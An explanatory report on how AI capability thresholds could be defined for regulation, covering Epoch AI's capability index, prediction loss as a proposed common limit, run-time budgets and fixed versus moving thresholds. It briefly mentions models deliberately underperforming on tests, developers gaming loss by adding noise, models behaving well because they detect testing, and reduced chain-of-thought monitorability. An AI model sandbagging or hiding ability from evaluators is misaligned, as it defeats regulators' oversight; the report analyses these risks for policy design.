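
An old reference model can be hard to place on the scale. In Epoch AI's earlier table, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 125.8, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, and a "Turbo" version from April 2024 scores 127.3. A rule about systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would have to specify the version, and even then, it could be unclear whether the rule covered a model that scored 128.

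Epoch AI has since improved how it calculates uncertainty. The original study's error bars showed only how far it could move a model's capability score before the overall fit became 5% worse. The current version uses Bayesian statistics to produce plausible sets of scores, each covering all the models. Barry (2026) notes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this allows direct comparisons between models. A regulator could count how often one model scores higher than another across thousands of these sets, which is more reliable than checking whether the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap.

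The intervals omit some sources of error. A perfect score would imply unlimited capability under the formula, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% puts capability 35 points above the difficulty, while 99% puts it only 23 points above. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score affects the results. The intervals also assume that scores reflect real ability. Epoch AI warns that developers may train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Under a legal threshold, a developer might instead make a model score badly on purpose, or the model might do so itself.

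A law therefore has to specify how much certainty it requires. Suppose a duty applies to models more capable than GPT-5.2, and there is a 73% chance that Gemini 3 Pro is ahead. Gemini 3 Pro would be covered if the law required only "more likely than not", but exempt if the regulator had to be 95% sure. It would be covered again if the developer had to be 95% sure that its model was not ahead. For a light duty such as filing a report, "more likely than not" is probably good enough. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to require the developer to show that its model is below the threshold, using tests of the specific ability that makes the model dangerous.

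## Prediction loss as a shared yardstick

An index built from test scores needs harder tests every year or two, and each new set shifts the scale slightly. Prediction loss avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on test questions. It measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use it to set common limits on their models. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but would make a poor limit.

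### From probabilities to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given "I really like", for example, it might give "chocolate" a probability of 25%. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes how to turn such probabilities into a loss. For each position in a text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

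L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token based on all the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss and perplexity always rank models the same way. The "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's figures is the loss.

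Developers split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte is roughly one English letter). The first developer splits the text into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 225. The second splits it into 200 tokens, and its model has a loss of 1.1 per token, for a total of 220. Dividing by the 1,000 bytes gives losses of 0.225 and 0.220 per byte, so the second model is the better predictor. Its loss per token is higher only because its tokens are longer, which makes each one harder to guess.

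Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A common limit per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Each developer also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, according to Kaplan (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's strongest internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but these figures don't show which model is better.

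### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store likely tokens in very few bits. In the example above, the second model could compress the text from 8,000 bits to about 317. Pachocki therefore sees progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI.

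机器之心 reports his reasons for basing a limit on loss. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It could give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that may carry more risk.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone they had agreed in advance. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki doesn't specify where the first limit should be or when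 it should start. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but doesn't know what they will be. At those losses, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (geometric mean).

Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

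1. Losses are difficult to compare across developers.
2. Loss is detached from evaluations that a developer could act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't reveal whether a model can write malware or help someone grow a virus.
3. Loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how much room for improvement is left. OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.732 for its best internal model. The avoidable part of that loss has fallen by 29% if the floor is 0.3, but by 57% if the floor is 0.6, which would put pretraining much closer to its limit.

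### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI published losses for 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

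Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding the unreleased model. The second line, which starts in February 2026, is 7.1 times as steep as the first. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. If loss keeps falling at the new rate of 0.156 a year, the loss of OpenAI's best model will fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in about four. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

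METR found no similar acceleration in the ECI. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the ECI began rising faster, but OpenAI's loss fell only slowly until early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, each 0.01 fall in loss corresponds to 6.4 ECI points at the old rate of loss improvement, but only 0.9 at the new rate. This comparison is rough because the ECI figure covers all companies, not just OpenAI. A regulator therefore can't convert a change in loss into a change in test performance at a fixed rate.

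Part of the pattern may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI cut text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement, and the flat stretch in the data would partly be a result of the change in tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

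Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they might improve at predicting code without improving much at anything else. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which found that open-weight models' losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material were strongly correlated. The same may not be true of OpenAI's models, which nobody outside the company can test in this way.

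### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. He compares models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's AECI. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Prediction loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
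| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI losses come from OpenAI's code and the Claude losses from Anthropic's data, so the two groups aren't comparable. Within each group, capability rose substantially while loss stayed almost the same. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points and the loss fell by only 0.002.

Suppose developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89. The agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher. No other limit would have helped, because any limit that permits GPT-4.5 also permits o3. The AECI relies mostly on Anthropic's private tests, but o3 also scores about four points above o1 on Epoch AI's public index.

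Two of Anthropic's newest models also rank differently by loss and by AECI score. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI score of 175.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. The 1.6-point difference may be within the margin of error, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3.

Ivanov's study estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's ECI score from its loss and its release date:

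ECI = a + b × loss + c × date

Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The coefficient c measures how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress would have happened even if their loss had stayed the same.

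Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models. The slowdown could easily be smaller. These developers were free to spend money on either pretraining or later training. Under a limit, they would presumably move money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and scores at a fixed loss would rise faster than before.

### How a developer could raise its loss

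Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen its loss on purpose with almost no downside. Customers buy the finished system and don't care about the loss of the pretrained model inside it. By contrast, to lower its ECI score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

Developers could end up with a higher loss without deliberately cheating. They normally shrink the weight updates towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can leave the measured loss higher. They could also train the model on additional goals besides prediction, or use text diffusion, a method that doesn't train directly on next-token prediction. According to Kaplan, changes like these could raise the loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

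Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some test tokens, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Blending a model's predictions with random noise is a milder trick that could be just as effective. If 90% of each probability comes from the model and 10% from the noise, the loss rises by up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.68 could then score about 0.78, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, and its developer could remove the noise after the test.

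Auditors would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. The researchers are less sure about changes that have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer might switch to predicting several tokens at once because the method works better, and nobody could easily tell whether the developer had gamed the limit.

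A limit on training compute is harder to evade, because a large cut in compute makes a model worse, whereas a developer may be able to raise its model's loss by one of these methods without making the model any less capable.

### Whether a limit would make models safer

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards a riskier kind of training. They could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning to it. They could even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement of loss. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to misbehave.

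As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason.

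The comparison also doesn't match the choice developers would face under a limit, which is between a strong pretrained model with moderate reinforcement learning and a weaker one with much more of it. Testing Kaplan's claim would require comparing two equally capable models, one built in each way.

OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan acknowledges both findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when instructed to. He expects stronger pretraining to improve the monitoring models as well, and thinks limiting only pretraining would be riskier. Neither company has published enough evidence to settle this.

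### Unused algorithmic progress

Larsen and colleagues support a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. However, they think other ways of slowing AI development would be better. Their main concern is that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause. Someone could leak or steal those methods, and a developer could use them all at once when the limit ended or when it decided to break the agreement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the same problem.

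The size of this effect depends on how fast research continues. If research kept making it possible to lower prediction loss by 0.156 a year, a six-month pause would leave an unused improvement of 0.078, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They also doubt that a limit on loss would work for long by itself, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further post-training. Such systems could probably build more capable ones despite the limit.

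### What a shared data set would fix

Larsen and colleagues believe a reasonable third party could fairly easily produce a shared data set for testing every frontier developer. If developers reported loss per byte on the same text, differences in tokens and private data would no longer distort the comparison. A large enough data set would also address the complaint about OpenAI's small sample of code. Until such a data set exists, regulators could still compare a company's new model with its previous one, if the company kept the same test text and units.

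A shared data set would also reduce the problem of the unknown floor. The floor depends on the text, so it would be the same for every model and cancel out when a regulator subtracted one model's loss from another's. But the regulator still wouldn't know how much further loss could fall.

But someone would have to choose the text, and the share of each kind of text works like a weight in an index. Suppose model P has a loss per byte of 0.20 on code and 0.30 on biology papers, while model Q has 0.24 and 0.25. If code makes up 80% of the data set, P has the lower loss (0.220 against 0.242). If biology makes up 80%, Q does (0.248 against 0.280). Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of mixture matters little when the mixtures are broad, although losses on individual data sets didn't always correlate as strongly.

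Average loss is also a poor guide to rare and dangerous skills. If one token in 1,000 comes from virology, lowering the loss on virology by 1 lowers the overall loss by only 0.001. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would need to report the loss on virology text separately, and would still need tests of what the finished system could help someone do.

Shared data would do little to stop developers from deliberately worsening their scores. Normally, the main worry about a public test is that developers will train on it to get better scores. Under a limit, they would want worse ones, and could leave text similar to the test out of pretraining and add it after the measurement. To catch this, an auditor would have to inspect the whole training process, and Pachocki doesn't say who would do that.

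Shared data would not answer Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning either. OpenAI measured GPT-4.5 and o3 on the same code, and the less capable model still had the lower loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measurements made after training, including a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for this, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much a limit should depend on loss.

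## Systems with different tools and running budgets

Prediction loss describes a model before anyone has given it a task, but the results people get from a system depend on how much they spend on running it. A model that fails at a problem in one minute may solve it in an hour, so it has no single capability score. A rule about systems "more capable than X" therefore has to specify a running budget as well as a set of tests.

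### Capability as a curve

The simplest way to spend more on running a model is to let it reason for longer before it answers. A user can also give it tools, such as a web browser or a computer for running code, and each use adds to the text the model has to process. Several copies of the model can work together, with some checking the others' work.

Repeated attempts can help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

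1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In practice the gain is usually smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Extra attempts also help only someone who can tell which answer is right.

Capability is therefore better described as a curve, s(x), the expected score when the user spends x on each task. Two systems' curves can cross, as in this invented example:

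| Spending per task | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 58% | 55% |
| $100 | 60% | 80% |

System F is more capable at $1 a task, and system G is more capable at $100. F might be a small model that gives good answers quickly but soon stops improving with more time, and G a large one that needs a long time to produce useful results. Each budget is in effect a separate test, and neither system is better on both.

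In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against the compute used at run time, and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

### How much a bigger budget helps

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured such curves for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each model far more tokens than usual, summarised its earlier work when it ran out of space, and let it submit up to 999 answers. They counted a run as a success if any answer was right.

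The gains from larger token budgets varied widely between tests. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, although that result comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing.

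For software tasks, the gain from a larger budget depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the largest budgets in common use added only 1.3 points on one coding benchmark and 0.3 on another. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but from a starting budget of 1 million tokens, well below what developers were already using to test coding.

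Budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget strongly affects time horizons. At 80% reliability, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. If a legal duty began at a horizon of 8 hours, the same models would be covered only when run with the larger budget.

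Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. As a result, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than on the smaller budget. If it doubled every five months on the smaller budget, it would double about every three months on the larger one. A regulator that kept an old, low budget for consistency would underestimate both the capability of the best models and the speed of progress.

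### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A rule for comparing F and G must specify what is held equal. Suppose that F costs $1 per million tokens and G costs $10. With a million tokens each, G leads 55% to 50% but spends ten times as much. With $10 each, F leads 58% to 55%. If F also produces tokens ten times as fast and each system runs as a single copy, F leads 50% to 30% in the time F takes to use a million tokens. With a spending limit of $100 each, G leads 80% to 60%.

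Giving each model the same number of tokens suits research on how models improve from one generation to the next. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations across a wide range of matched budgets. Equal token budgets are less suitable for a law that covers several companies, because tokens differ in length and cost.

If the concern is misuse by someone with little money, it makes more sense to compare systems at the same low budget. A score at $1 or $10 a task shows what a lone amateur could get from the system. A state or a large criminal group would pay for whatever works, so the relevant figure is the system's best result at any spending up to a high limit. Comparing systems over the same amount of time matters when an attacker has a deadline, such as when defenders will fix a software flaw within a day.

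A laboratory that uses its own model for research pays what it costs to run the model, not the public price. It can run thousands of copies at once, but it has a limited number of chips. It needs to know how much useful work the system can do in a month on those chips, and whether its researchers could do the same work for less.

A fixed dollar limit can also be more than enough for one task and too little for another. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending that rises because models are doing larger tasks from spending that rises because they use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A rule could account for task size by setting the budget as a share of the human cost. At 10% of a wage of $150 an hour, the budget would be $15 for a one-hour task and $1,500 for a 100-hour task.

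High spending limits make testing expensive. Running 100 tasks five times each costs up to $50,000 with a limit of $100 per run, and up to $5 million with a limit of $10,000. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Until such methods work, a score that is still rising at the highest budget tested is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

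### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a model and people would make equal progress on the same problem. METR assumes that models make quick progress at first and then slow down more than people do, so the model is better value below this budget and people are better value above it.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

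METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026. Some of the apparent gains were luck. When METR re-ran the solutions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the improvements vanished, so those models' horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.3% at its horizon.

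The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest estimate, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. METR's estimate of human effort probably leaves out some work, including research others had published, so the true horizons may be longer. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere.

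The measure suits a laboratory deciding whether to spend its next $1,000 on a model or on a researcher. It is less useful when people and models do research together, since they may achieve more than either would alone. It also stops working once a model beats people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. A regulator could then compare the cost of getting the same result from each.

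### Can running compute replace training compute?

If using more compute at run time makes a model more capable, a developer might stay below a training threshold and make up the difference when the model runs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more compute at run time to match one trained with 10^27. The smaller model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds.

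Ord cites an estimate that multiplying running compute by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. A 10,000-fold increase in running compute is four successive tenfold increases, so it would improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by between 3^4 and 10^4, or 81 to 10,000. The model in the example would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 operations. The low end of that range is still below the American threshold.

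If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. Few users could afford that for everything they do, and it is too much for a free chatbot, but it is very little for someone who needs help with a single step in making a weapon. Ord therefore expects the danger to appear first in a small number of important tasks.

The main reply is that training still determines how much a system can gain from running compute. As Ord acknowledges, performance often levels off after running compute grows by a few orders of magnitude, and models with more training also benefit from extra running compute. Measurements by McFadyen and colleagues partly support this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models they tested levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with larger budgets. The later models' advantage came mainly from solving harder problems,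 and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

But this evidence is about newer training, which doesn't necessarily use more compute. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model still improving on Humanity's Last Exam at 5 million tokens without being told whether its answers were right. Vladimir Nesov estimates that Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. So the reply is a good argument that a weak model can't reach the frontier through a larger running budget, but it does little to justify setting the threshold at any particular number of operations.

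Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pretraining, for models that are then trained to use a lot of compute when they run. This would close part of the gap, but developers now train so many models to reason at length that the lower figure could become the main threshold.

### The test set-up is part of the measurement

Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a system's full ability, can change a score even when the budget stays the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that a single run with 5 million tokens solved 42% of the questions on average. When they split the same budget into ten separate runs, 61% of the questions were solved in at least one run. On FrontierMath, the average gain from splitting was under 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse.

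Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the testers told models whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when they didn't. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer can see at once whether the attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find out. A test of cyberattack skills should therefore usually include feedback, while a biology test that tells models which answers are right could exaggerate the danger.

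Comparisons between companies are also a problem because a developer knows how to get the best from its own models but usually has to test a rival's as the rival sells them. Kaplan compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index in December 2026. If Anthropic ran its own models in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public form, the scores favour Anthropic. The comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5 would be less affected, since Anthropic developed neither.

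McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple set-up, but that may suit some models better than others. For a legal threshold, it would be safer to test each system in both a common set-up and the strongest one its developer uses or sells, and to count the higher score. A developer that wants to avoid a duty has little reason to search for a better set-up, so outside testers should also be free to look for one.

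### Tools that arrive after release

A model can become more capable after its release without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by connecting them to tools and databases. Researchers can express such improvements as compute-equivalent gains, but adding a tool does not change a legal count of training operations.

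Suppose a duty begins when a system scores 70% on a cyberattack test while spending no more than $100 per task. Model F scores 60% when its developer releases it. Six months later, another company sells a tool that raises the score to 75%, and F's developer may not know about it. The toolmaker can turn away suspicious customers, but it can't retrain F to refuse dangerous requests. A rule that covers only models would miss the change, and a rule that covers only the toolmaker would leave out F's developer, the company best able to respond.

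One remedy is a safety margin at release. If earlier tools have typically raised scores by up to 15 points, the duty could begin at 55% instead of 70%, which would cover F from the start. The margin would also cover some models that never reach 70%, so it suits duties that a regulator can lift later. It should also allow for cheaper computing. If the cost of running F halves each year, work that costs $400 today will meet the $100 limit in two years.

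For models that a company runs on its own computers, the law could also require new tests at regular intervals and whenever a major tool appears. It could require toolmakers to report large gains in capability to the regulator and to the model's developer, who could then add safeguards or restrict access. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict or recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the tests before its release need a larger margin and a more generous budget.

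## Thresholds that stay fixed, are adjusted, or follow the frontier

A safety margin chosen at release goes out of date as tools improve and computing gets cheaper. Legislators must therefore decide whether a threshold should change over time and, if so, what should change it. Each of the four main designs depends on a different view of where the danger comes from.

### Four designs

A fixed threshold stays at one level until somebody amends the law. This suits harms that depend on a model's absolute ability, since a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Setting a fixed threshold also means assuming that society's defences will stay the same. If every company that makes DNA to order started screening its orders, the same model would be less dangerous and the threshold might be too strict. When a threshold is fixed in training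 compute, the level of capability it corresponds to rises each year, because the same number of operations produces a better model.

An adjusted threshold corrects for this with a formula:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

T₀ is the original figure, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The view of risk stays the same, and the formula is only meant to keep the measure in line with capability. If the law states g as a number, developers can work out the threshold years ahead, but estimates of g differ widely. If the law instead ties g to a published estimate, whoever produces the estimate decides which models the duties cover.

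A frontier-relative threshold depends on the best current model. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This design assumes that models are dangerous while they are new, and that defenders catch up with older ones. That may be true for software, since defenders can use last year's model to find and fix the flaws it would reveal to an attacker. It is much less plausible for pathogens, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

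A variant uses the best freely available model as the reference. It assumes that a closed model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is equally capable. Regulators can use this argument to decide whether to restrict the closed model, but not to conclude that either model is safe.

The last design compares AI with people. It assumes that danger begins when a system can do things people can't do, check or stop. Unaided human ability changes slowly, so this threshold would behave much like a fixed one.

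### One model, five answers

Suppose a law takes effect in January 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Two years later, a developer trains model Z using 3 × 10^25 operations. The largest training run by then has used 5 × 10^26. On a biology test, Z scores 70, the best open-weight model scores 65, and human experts average 80.

| Threshold | Level in January 2029 | Model Z | Do duties apply? |
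|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Adjusted for a threefold yearly gain | 1.1 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Best open-weight model | 65 in biology | 70 | Yes |
| Human experts | 80 in biology | 70 | No |

These answers can change even if Z is not trained further. If the law's adjustment were based on efficiency growing only 1.5-fold a year, the adjusted threshold would be 4.4 × 10^25 and Z would not be covered. If another company releases an open-weight model that scores 72, Z drops below the open-weight threshold, although it is no worse at biology. If someone sells a tool that raises Z's score to 82, Z exceeds the human threshold.

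### US export controls on computers

The United States has the longest experience of moving a threshold of this kind. During the Cold War it began restricting exports of powerful computers, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials needed a single scale for very different machines, and from the early 1990s they used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Each processor's rating was its calculating rate multiplied by an adjustment for word length, meaning the number of bits it handled at once:

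rating = rate × (1/3 + word length/96)

The adjustment factor was 1 for 64-bit operations and two-thirds for 32-bit ones. In shared-memory machines, the first processor counted in full and each additional one at 75%, so four processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each came to 3,250 MTOPS. Both adjustments were judgments about how useful extra bits and processors were, so CTP was an index with fixed weights.

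In 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For the group that included China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence for any computer above a performance limit, which was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Announced | Military limit (MTOPS) | Civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
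| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Presidents announced five increases in two and a half years. Over the six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold.

The main justification was availability. Under a long-standing principle of export law known as foreign availability, a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere. Officials extended this argument to American machines that would soon be too common to track. The limits therefore followed the market, much as a threshold tied to the best open-weight model would. The Biden administration applied the same reasoning in its 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

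The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised this process. In 1998 it found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 limits lacked empirical analysis to support its conclusion that such computers were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. By then, Congress required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign availability, the military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. In 2002, GAO found that the report supporting the rise to 190,000 MTOPS did not fully meet these requirements.

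GAO's criticism applies equally to AI. Wide availability shows that a control has become hard to enforce, but the machine or model may still be harmful.

In December 2000, GAO also criticized the measure itself. Buyers could link many computers below the limit into a cluster that performed well above it, so GAO considered MTOPS ratings of single machines an outdated basis for control and recommended that experts look for alternatives.

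In 2006, the government replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). APP counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations typically need. It gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 to other processors. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second. The limit rose from an initial 0.75 to 70 by the early 2020s.

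APP was a poor measure of AI chips because it ignores numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which neural network training mostly uses. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate limit for AI chips, now called Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. A chip that performs twice as many operations at half the length gets the same score. State AI laws do not adjust for operation length.

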